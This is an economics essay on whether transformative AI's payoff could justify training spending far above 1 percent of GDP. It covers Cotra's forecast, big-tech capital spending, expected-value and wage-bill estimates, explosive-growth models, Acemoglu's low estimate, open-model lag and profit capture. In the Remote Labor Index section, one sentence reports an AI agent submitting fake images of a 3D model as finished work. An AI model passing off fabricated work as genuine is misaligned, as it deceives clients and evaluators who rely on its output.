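# Would the expected payoff of transformative AI justify spending far more than one percent of GDP?

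## The one percent ceiling and the case for testing it

Transformative AI is AI that would affect the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Anyone forecasting its arrival has to guess how much developers will spend on building it. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was for some years the leading forecast of its kind. Cotra assumed that the computing power ("compute") for the largest training run, the computation that produces a model, would never cost more than about 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy. For the United States in 2026, that is roughly $315 billion.

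Cotra based the one percent ceiling on two twentieth-century government projects, not on what transformative AI would be worth to an investor. If the payoff is big enough and the investor can keep enough of it, the ceiling could be several times too low.

### Why the forecast needs a spending figure

The forecast compares the compute that a transformative model would require with the compute that a developer could afford. Cotra used biology to estimate the compute required. According to a summary of her method by the research institute Epoch AI, her lowest estimate is based on the processing that one human brain does between birth and age 32 (a median of about 10^28 arithmetic operations after adjustments), and her highest on the processing that all nervous systems have done over the course of evolution (about 10^41). Four other estimates lie between these, and Cotra weighted all six.

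Affordability depends on three trends. Algorithms improve, so a given result takes less compute. Compute gets cheaper, and Cotra expected its price to halve every two and a half years. Developers also become willing to spend more. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky explains that the forecast date is when AI labs can spend as much as the training costs. Cotra's median forecast was 2050.

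Raising the ceiling from 1 percent to 10 percent of GDP would let developers buy ten times as much compute. At Cotra's rate of price decline, they would otherwise wait about eight years for the same gain. A factor of ten is small compared with the thirteen orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest biological estimates, but eight years is a long time in a forecast that people use for planning.

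### How Cotra arrived at 1 percent

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar quotes the steps of Cotra's derivation. Cotra began with a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. To reach that figure, spending on the largest run would have to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google.

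Cotra then asked what a company that had already reached $1 billion would pay by 2040 for a chance at a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of around ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion, and she guessed that one could borrow 10 to 50 percent of that ($100 billion to $500 billion) for a single risky venture. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. So a project costing hundreds of billions looked feasible by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments bring a project's total cost to between two and ten times the cost of the final training run's compute, which left about $100 billion for the run.

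Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra described this as a doubling time of about two years, while the inputs Hadshar compares use 2.5 years.

Spending cannot keep growing at that pace, so Cotra capped the cost of a single run's compute at 1 percent of GDP. She based the cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which by her figures cost about 1.7 and 3.6 percent of one year's GDP, spread over several years. After reaching the cap, spending would grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year. The two projects are evidence of what a government was once willing to spend. Neither had a commercial return to set against its cost, so they offer little guidance on how much an investor should spend on a technology that might multiply the size of the economy.

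If the cost of the largest training run kept doubling every two years, it would reach the ceiling in about 2042. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used the same threshold, $233 billion based on 2021 GDP, and gave 2040 as the best guess for crossing it, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. If GDP grew 3 percent a year after 2021, the ceiling would not allow a $1 trillion run until about 2070.

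Other forecasters thought even Cotra's early figures were much too high. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, some thirty superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, estimated the cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, and their later answers implied a doubling time of 8.4 years. Some argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that the big technology companies were cutting budgets. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs on spending, hardware prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to around 2090. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the delay than any other input. Cotra also wrote in 2022 that a market downturn had made a $1 billion run by 2025 a little less likely.

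The superforecasters' figure was the first to prove too low. By 2023, estimates of the cost of the most expensive run to date already exceeded it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with data for 2020 to 2025 and finds that she was close on willingness to spend. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year when it was about 200 percent. Her accuracy on spending supports the growth path but doesn't test the ceiling, because spending on a single run has not come near it.

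### The calculation Cotra proposed

A reader of the 2020 draft objected to basing the ceiling on one country's GDP. The reader argued that multinational corporations would probably do the spending and that their fortunes depend on the world economy, so the limit might be two or three doublings higher. Cotra replied that she had considered using world output but had then wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination would be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP because it had more reference points.

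In the same reply she described a better method. It starts by estimating the surplus a transformative model would create for the world, the part of that surplus the firm would capture as profit, and the size of the leading firm over time. From these it works back to what a rational firm would invest. She thought the first step followed easily from the definition of transformative AI. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she defined it as AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. After a decade at that rate, the economy would be sixteen times its starting size, compared with 1.3 times at the present rate.

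The reader expected actual spending to differ from the rational amount, perhaps by exceeding it. Much of the wealth Microsoft created went to global development because one of its owners chose to give it away, and money for transformative AI might also come from a budget for altruism or exploration. Cotra agreed that spending could be irrational but guessed that firms would more likely spend too little, since the profits could be unprecedented and firms might be unable to raise the capital.

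If she is right, 1 percent of GDP could be a fair prediction of what firms will spend and still be well below what the payoff would justify. Her proposed calculation would give the justified amount.

### One run, one cluster, one sector's budget

Commentators often compare the one percent ceiling with whatever large AI figure is in the news. Most of those figures measure something else.

The ceiling applies to the compute cost of one run. A developer who buys chips uses them for many purposes over their life, so Epoch AI charges a run only for the part of that life it takes up:

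*hardware cost of a run = (training time ÷ time until replacement) × number of chips × price per chip*

Epoch AI assumed that chips are replaced after two years. On that assumption, a training run that occupied all of a hypothetical cluster with $100 billion of chips for 100 days would use up about 14 percent of the chips' working life. It would therefore cost about $14 billion, plus electricity.

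The cluster costs the full $100 billion to buy, plus buildings, networking and power supply. A developer needs this money before the run starts, and it can be several times the cost of the run itself. A whole project also costs more than its final run, for the reasons Cotra gave. *Report on frontier model training* puts the total cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about $500 million, compared with about $60 million to rent the hardware for its final run. The ratio is about eight, within Cotra's range of two to ten.

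The largest figures are for a sector's yearly capital expenditure, which is what its firms spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected this data for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle for a model that infers future growth from investment.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five firms | Share of US GDP |
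|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Firms have since raised their plans. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) reports that total for four of the five firms after first-quarter results, up from the $690 billion Wachter and Wachter gave for the same four.

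The shares of GDP compare the firms' worldwide spending with the output of the United States alone. The totals also include Amazon's warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and they leave out smaller owners of AI data centers, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), estimated AI investment on US soil at a lower share, about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. She counted only the spending on computers above its trend before the boom, and added data center construction and networking equipment.

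So the sector's budget has passed 1 percent of US GDP on one measure and was close to it on another, but no single training run has passed it. Amazon, the biggest spender of the five, planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, or 0.6 percent of GDP, on everything it builds. The labs that train the models spend much less. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in an entry from November 2026, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, growing fourfold a year. Even if all of that had gone into one run, the run would have cost about a thirtieth of the ceiling.

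The gap between total spending and the cost of a single training run may also persist as budgets grow. Several forecasters in the 2022 tournament noted that developers avoid runs longer than a few months, which limits how much compute one run can use. They also suggested that developers might shift to modular systems, so that total spending climbs while each experiment stays small. Other forecasters suggested instead that the ceiling on spending could rise almost without limit if AI enlarges the economy or speeds up its own development.

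### The test for spending more

Lennart Heim, who studies compute governance, told Fortune (2024) that the capabilities would "need to be quite good" to justify spending 1 percent of GDP on one training run. Two standard tools make it possible to calculate how good they would need to be.

Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-five chance of $10 trillion has an expected value of $2 trillion, even though nobody will ever receive exactly that sum. Present value is what a future sum is worth today, after a discount for time and risk. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a payment due in *t* years is worth the payment divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. Together, for an investment in transformative AI, they give

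*expected present value = p × k × V ÷ (1 + r)^t*

where *p* is the probability of success, *V* the value that the AI creates and *k* the capture share, the fraction of that value which the investor keeps as profit.

In a hypothetical example, with figures that are illustrative and not forecasts, a firm is weighing a $1 trillion outlay, about 3 percent of US GDP, on a single attempt at transformative AI. Success would come in ten years and create value worth $100 trillion at that date, and the firm would keep a fifth of it, or $20 trillion. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the firm's share would be worth $7.7 trillion today. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the expected present value is about $1.5 trillion, roughly 50 percent more than the outlay. If success takes fifteen years and everything else stays the same, the expected present value falls to $0.96 trillion, slightly less than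 the outlay.

The $1 trillion covers the whole attempt. By Cotra's ratio, $100 billion to $500 billion of it would be compute for the final run, or 0.3 to 1.6 percent of GDP. Total spending could therefore be three times the one percent ceiling while the final run stays below that ceiling.

The $1 trillion project is profitable as a whole, but a smaller outlay might do nearly as well. The firm should spend more only while the added expected gain, in present value, exceeds the added cost. If $300 billion would already give a 15 percent chance of success in ten years, the last $700 billion would add five percentage points, worth about $0.39 trillion. The extra spending would lose money, so the firm should stop at $300 billion. The extra $700 billion would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than nine points. Wachter and Wachter use the textbook form of this rule, in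 which a firm adds capital until the expected yearly return on the last unit equals the user cost of capital. The user cost is the return investors require plus the asset's loss of value.

The formula omits the remaining item on Cotra's list, firm size, which limits how much money a company can raise. An outlay can pass the test and still be more than any company can finance, which was one of Cotra's reasons for guessing that firms would spend too little.

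## Estimating the value of automating most human labor

The $1 trillion example assumed that *V*, the value the AI creates, is $100 trillion. An actual estimate usually starts with what the world pays its workers, because AI that could do their jobs would supply labor, which already has a price. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put that wage bill at about $50 trillion a year.

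Several deductions turn the wage bill into a yearly gain. The percentages in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Step | Change | Left, per year |
|---|---|---|
| World labor compensation | | $50 trillion |
| Keep only the tasks AI takes over (60 percent, by pay) | −$20 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Subtract the cost of running the AI (half the old wages) | −$15 trillion | $15 trillion |
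| Subtract the value lost when displaced workers move to other work (a sixth of their old pay) | −$5 trillion | $10 trillion |

Running costs include chips, electricity and the people who check the results. The last deduction allows for bottlenecks. Workers who lose their tasks to AI add to output only by doing something else, and as more of them move into the tasks that AI can't yet do, an extra hour of that work is worth less.

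Falling prices matter most when AI does more of a task than people did. If AI produced ten times as much legal drafting as lawyers do now, the drafting would be worth less than ten times what clients pay today, because clients already buy the drafting they value most. The table leaves out the value of extra volume, so its estimate is conservative in this respect.

Suppose the gain of $10 trillion a year starts in five years and never ends. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it is worth $100 trillion on the day it starts, the same sum that the earlier example assumed. Today it is worth

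*present value = yearly gain ÷ r ÷ (1 + r)^t = $10 trillion ÷ 0.10 ÷ 1.10^5 ≈ $62 trillion*

At a 15 percent discount rate, the gain is worth about $33 trillion. At 10 percent, it would be worth $89 trillion if it grew 3 percent a year along with the economy, and $38 trillion if it lasted only ten years. If someone else would have built the same AI a year later anyway, the spending buys only a year's head start, worth less than $6 trillion.

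Spending $1 trillion would break even for the world as a whole if it had a 1.6 percent chance of creating $62 trillion. The investor would need a higher chance of success because it would keep only part of the gain.

### Why the wage bill is neither the gain nor the profit

If a task costs $100 in wages and AI does it for $95, payrolls shrink by $100 and the economy gains $5. The wages AI displaces are therefore a poor measure of how much richer people become. Economists call it "so-so automation" when AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces.

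Output can also rise greatly while total wages barely change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but total labor income is only half a percent higher. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

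Even the rise in GDP overstates the value of automation. A 32 percent increase on 2026 output of roughly $31.5 trillion would be about $10 trillion a year, but the scenario also has a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would otherwise be, and someone has to pay for the extra capital. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by 13 percent, or about $4 trillion a year. Most of the remaining $6 trillion is the return on the extra capital.

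The AI developer keeps only part of that capital income as profit. Chipmakers, power companies and data center owners also take a share, and competition between AI suppliers passes some of the savings on to their customers.

### The case for a prize in the tens of trillions

In 2024 Epoch AI put world labor compensation at about $60 trillion a year and argued that, if AI could effectively substitute for human labor, investing trillions to capture even a fraction of that amount would make economic sense. One percent of it is $600 billion a year, which is worth $3.7 trillion today if it starts in five years and is discounted at 10 percent. This calculation gives the value of success but not the likelihood of success at any given level of spending. Potlogea and Ho, who also work with Epoch AI, use similar reasoning to explain why investing $25 trillion in a single year is optimal in their group's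 GATE model.

Epoch AI added that growth could speed up tenfold or more. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the fullest argument for this. A country can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the last. AI that can replace a worker removes that limit by making labor what economists call accumulable. The country can spend its output on chips that do the work of people, and this larger workforce produces more output to reinvest.

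Their simplest model has no technical progress at all. Savings go either to ordinary capital or to AI workers, and the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if

*cost of one AI worker ≤ (savings rate)^(10/7) × $150,000*

One estimate puts the cost of an AI worker at $15,000, the price of enough hardware to perform 10^15 operations per second, a best guess of the human brain's processing. At that cost, the economy would have to save about 20 percent of its output, which is ordinary by Western historical standards. If an AI worker cost $50,000, it would have to save 46 percent.

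A richer version of the model includes research. Everyone can use an idea at once, so an economy that doubles its machines, AI workers and research effort more than doubles its output, unless ideas become harder to find too quickly. Using the best available estimate of how quickly this happens, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth keeps accelerating under fairly weak assumptions. They also point out that automating most tasks within a few years would cause a surge in output even if faster growth didn't last.

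They weigh nine objections to this, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They find many of these too vague to put a limit on growth. Still, they give only about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century.

The discounting formula fails for growth at that pace, because a gain that grows faster than the discount rate has an infinite present value, which can't be right. Discount rates would probably rise as well, because people who expect to soon be much richer demand a higher return for waiting. Korinek and colleagues leave this link out of their model but note that it could raise the return on capital substantially. An investor who expects explosive growth should therefore not discount the payoff at today's rates.

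### Acemoglu's 0.7 percent

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reached a far lower figure. In Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting:

*gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks*

A critical reply, *contra acemoglu on ai*, traces the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. One study estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and another that automation would be profitable in 23 percent of those. Multiplying the two gives less than 5 percent of the economy. The abstract of the 2024 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the gain in total factor productivity at no more than a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, which implies an average cost saving of about 15 percent on the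 affected tasks.

Acemoglu thought even 0.71 percent might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much of the remaining work depends on context and has no objective outcome for an AI to learn from.

A gain of 0.71 percent of US output is worth about $220 billion a year. If the gain built up evenly over ten years and then lasted, it would be worth about $1.5 trillion today at a 10 percent discount rate. The five large technology companies are forecast to spend more than that on capital investment in 2026 and 2027 combined, although they sell to the whole world. If Acemoglu is right, even an investor who captured all of the US gain would have little reason to spend $1 trillion on one attempt.

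The critical reply mainly objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important channels. The inputs also go out of date quickly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept the two-factor framework but re-estimated both factors from newer studies.

### What separates the estimates

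Korinek and colleagues use an extended version of Acemoglu's formula, which puts low and high estimates on one scale. They split the share of tasks into the tasks AI can affect and how often people actually use it for them. They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | Tasks AI can affect | Share of that work done with AI | Cost saving | Productivity gain | GDP gain |
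|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% | 32.4% |

The modest scenario's productivity gain almost exactly matches Acemoglu's figure. In the extreme scenario, each of the three inputs is two to three times as large, and because the formula multiplies them, the gain is nearly twenty times as large without any exotic mechanism. The authors' figures for mid-2026 were 14 percent for tasks affected and 10 percent for use, so AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

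The explosive-growth estimates are higher because they look beyond 2030 and assume AI that can replace nearly all labor, including physical work. They also assume that AI speeds up research. Korinek and colleagues find that this faster research adds well under 1 percent to productivity by 2030, since research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. They call the figure a likely lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

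The estimate also depends heavily on bottlenecks. William Baumol observed that sectors with slow productivity growth, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. The same can happen between tasks. A hospital with free, instant diagnosis still needs nurses, and the number of nurses then limits how many patients it can treat.

Economists measure the strength of this effect by the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily the economy replaces one task with another when their relative prices change. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. Suppose that AI did half of all tasks, by value, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. Output would then double if the workers doing the other half carried on as before, and quadruple if all the displaced workers joined them. These gains are large but limited, and the limit rises only when AI takes over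 more of the remaining tasks.

Potlogea and Ho argue that skeptics make too much of Baumol effects. In the GATE model, with an elasticity of about 0.6, growth passes 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of them. After they added investor uncertainty, obstacles to changing jobs and a gap between the value AI developers create and the share they keep, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They concede that the default version, which forecasts 23 percent growth in 2027, is far too aggressive. The model also leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology, two of the most likely bottlenecks. It is better evidence that partial automation could have a large effect than of how large that effect would be.

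AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) judged in May that the skeptics were ahead so far. In most sectors, fewer than 10 percent of firms were using AI, and US patents per researcher showed no upturn. These figures measure adoption and research output, while the evidence on AI's capabilities has changed much faster.

### How much paid work AI can do

The most direct measure is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

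In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Acemoglu thought AI would struggle with hard tasks because they lack an objective measure of success. Many of the projects also lack one, since Mazeika and colleagues dropped detailed scoring rubrics because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. AI now completes a large share of these projects, so his low figure for the tasks that AI can affect looks much harder to defend than it did in 2024.

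Still, the 41.3 percent figure can't go straight into the wage-bill calculation, because it doesn't measure the share of the world's work that AI can do. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork, and it excludes physical labor, projects that involve dealing with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project also comes with a complete brief, whereas employees often have to work out for themselves what needs doing. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

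The score also gives every project equal weight, regardless of price. The median project cost $200, less than a third of the average, so if an agent passed mostly cheap projects, its score would be much higher than the share of the money it earned.

Failed attempts add to the cost of using AI. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. At a 16.1 percent success rate, that is up to $930 per accepted project, more than the average freelancer charged. At 41.3 percent and the same budget, it would be about $360. The client also has to identify the failures. In one July project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself could tell. AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three, so they could not replace human judges.

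## How much of that value the investor would keep

The owner can recover its outlay only from its own share of the $62 trillion gain in the last example. If the $1 trillion attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the world's expected gain is $12.4 trillion. An owner that keeps 5 percent of the gain can expect $0.62 trillion, so on average it loses $380 billion on a project that leaves the world more than $11 trillion better off.

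This table shows how the example changes with the capture share when profit and gain are both measured in present value. The figures are still illustrations, not forecasts.

| Capture share | Owner's profit from success, in present value | Chance of success needed to recover $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.2 trillion | 81% |
| 5% | $3.1 trillion | 32% |
| 10% | $6.2 trillion | 16% |
| 20% (as in the first example) | $12.4 trillion | 8% |
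| 100% (the world as a whole) | $62 trillion | 1.6% |

Firms in other industries face the same problem. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the example of drug companies. Regulators approve only 13.8 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials, so each success has to pay for about seven attempts. A company won't make those attempts if it expects rivals to copy its successes at once.

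### Nordhaus's 2 percent

The best-known estimate of the capture share comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He studied profits and productivity in US nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001, reasoning that profits would have risen strongly with productivity if innovators had kept most of the value they created. He concluded that they kept about 2.2 percent of it, and that most of the gain went to customers through lower prices.

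He arrived at that figure from an initial share of about 7 percent, which then shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up. For a gain that lasts forever, the arithmetic is roughly

*capture share = initial share × r ÷ (r + yearly erosion)*

At a discount rate *r* of 10 percent, this gives 0.07 × 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 2.3 percent. An AI developer whose share started at half the gain and shrank at the same pace would keep 17 percent. If its share shrank by 50 percent a year instead, it would keep 8 percent.

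Nordhaus's figure is an average across all kinds of innovation over half a century, including better management and other improvements that nobody could patent or sell. A single firm with a dominant product can do far better than that. He also counted only profit above the normal return on capital, so comparing his 2 percent with the full outlay slightly understates the investor's return. On the other hand, machine makers in 1960 could often rely on patents and years of secrecy, and neither has protected AI developers for long.

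### How long a lead lasts

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. Many companies sell access to the same model, which keeps its price close to the cost of running it and limits what a leading lab can charge for a similar one.

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that with each generation, open models have taken half as long to match the generation's first leading model.

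Public benchmarks probably make open models' lag look too short, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found longer lags. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the leading open model of June 2026, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, against 80 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

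A single lead of that length is worth little compared with the outlay. Suppose the owner keeps half of the yearly gain until imitators catch up and nothing afterward. At a 10 percent discount rate, the capture share is 1.6 percent for a four-month lead, 4.5 percent for a one-year lead and 19 percent for a five-year lead. With a four-month lead, the owner would receive $0.97 trillion and lose money even if success were certain. The actual amount would be even lower because customers take time to adopt a new technology.

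But a developer that keeps improving its models can renew its lead and continue charging for the difference between its newest model and the best open one. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that difference is worth little to most organizations, because their workflows and legal duties hold them back more than the quality of the model does. Results on the Remote Labor Index suggest otherwise. Anthropic's best score more than doubled between July and November 2026, so a four-month lag could determine whether a client accepts the work.

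Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not by the factor of ten that roughly separates the leaders from many Chinese and open-model developers. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) can be enough to distill the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies lose a good deal of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science, while its largest distilled copy scored 62.1 percent and its smallest 33.8 percent.

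Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* predicts that enforcement will make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. A lab could protect its best model by withholding it, but it would then have to earn its return from a few trusted customers or from its own use of the model.

### Prices and margins

The price of a given level of AI performance falls very fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time, and found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On a science test, the cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest performance band and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Epoch AI had earlier measured declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it used prices per token, which don't reflect the growing number of tokens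 that newer models use.

Prices can fall without shrinking margins, because costs fall too. Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by using open-weight models, whose hosts can't charge much above cost. They attributed about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms and smaller declines to hardware and competition. The price figures therefore don't show that profits erode five- or tenfold a year, though they do show that a developer can't rely for long on income from a model it has already built.

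Buyers still pay a great deal for the best models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records prices from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), as quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, reports usage data in which open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of equal intelligence but supplied less than 30 percent of tokens. Most firms also concentrated their use on one model. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

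That loyalty may be weakening. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, were open-weight in August 2026. OpenRouter isn't representative, since most Claude users don't use it, but executives interviewed for Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described the same shift. One of them, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

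### Suppliers, customers and the state as claimants

Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe AI labs as having customers who can switch providers by changing a setting and suppliers who face little competition. They expect profits to concentrate in those suppliers and in the firms that use AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, is the clearest example of such a supplier. By the projections they cite, AI chips will take 60 percent of the output of its 3-nanometer process in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027, up from 9 percent in 2025. Nvidia and three memory makers are in a similar position. Nvidia and TSMC currently ration supply although they could raise prices, so they could take a larger share of the profits later.

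The labs' profits were small relative to their sales in 2026. Anthropic expected its first operating profit in the second quarter, about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, or about 5 percent of revenue, and a return to losses later in the year. Low profit during rapid growth is weak evidence about profit at maturity. But labs may not be able to stop reinvesting, because a lab that stops falls behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare them to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead, and by 1980 it needed to be rescued.

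Governments also take a share. An ordinary profit tax discourages investment less than it appears to if the firm can deduct the outlay from other income, because the tax then reduces the loss from failure as well as the profit from success. A special tax that applies only to success would not reduce the loss. If it took half the owner's profit, a 10 percent capture share would become 5 percent, and the investment in the example would need a 32 percent chance of success instead of 16 percent.

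Nationalization would have the same effect unless the government paid full compensation. The risk of either is probably highest if AI displaces many workers and makes its owner extraordinarily rich, the same outcome that would justify the spending. An investor who ignores this risk will therefore overestimate returns most in the scenarios where AI is most profitable.

### What could raise the share

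Investors could most obviously keep a large share of the value if AI sped up its own development. Leading labs can run more copies of better models on their research than followers can. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the benefit was noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If research went five times faster, a follower four months behind would trail by what is now 20 months of progress. The follower might still reach each level of capability only four months late, but customers would have more reason to pay for the leader's model in the meantime.

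A product can also improve as more people use it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. They think AI labs will find it harder to improve this way, since corporate customers usually keep their data and forbid labs to train on it. Coding is a possible exception.

Controlling hardware may be a more durable advantage than controlling a model. A rival that copies a model still needs chips and electricity to run it, and replacing a large part of the world's labor would take enormous amounts of both. If hardware stayed scarce, an investor that had spent much of its $1 trillion on data centers would earn money from them whichever model won. It would earn less if supply caught up or its chips became obsolete. Having few competitors would also help. According to Interconnects, a newsletter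 on open models, there are only four substantial providers of closed models, and customers are more loyal than most coverage suggests.

No lab has yet shown that any of these advantages can last. Without a lasting advantage, the 20 percent share in the first example looks too high, and an investor should test whether the outlay pays off at shares of 2 to 10 percent. With a 20 percent chance of success, the $1 trillion attempt breaks even if the investor keeps 8 percent of the value.

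### Why a government would count differently

A government can count benefits to its citizens that no firm could turn into profit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its residents received the same proportion of the gain, success would be worth $15.5 trillion to them, and a public outlay of $1 trillion would break even at a 6.5 percent chance of success. If the government collected a quarter of that gain in taxes, its revenue alone would be $3.9 trillion, more than a private owner with a 5 percent share would receive. It might collect less if income moved from wages to capital, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, because most countries tax wages more heavily than capital income.

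Competition that ruins a private investor can be good for a government, since its citizens get the AI more cheaply. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle powers, such as the European countries, jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the best. They want it to keep the model market competitive, so that more of the value goes to the firms using AI, and they consider it affordable. Private AI investment in China, where most of the leading open models come from, was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States.

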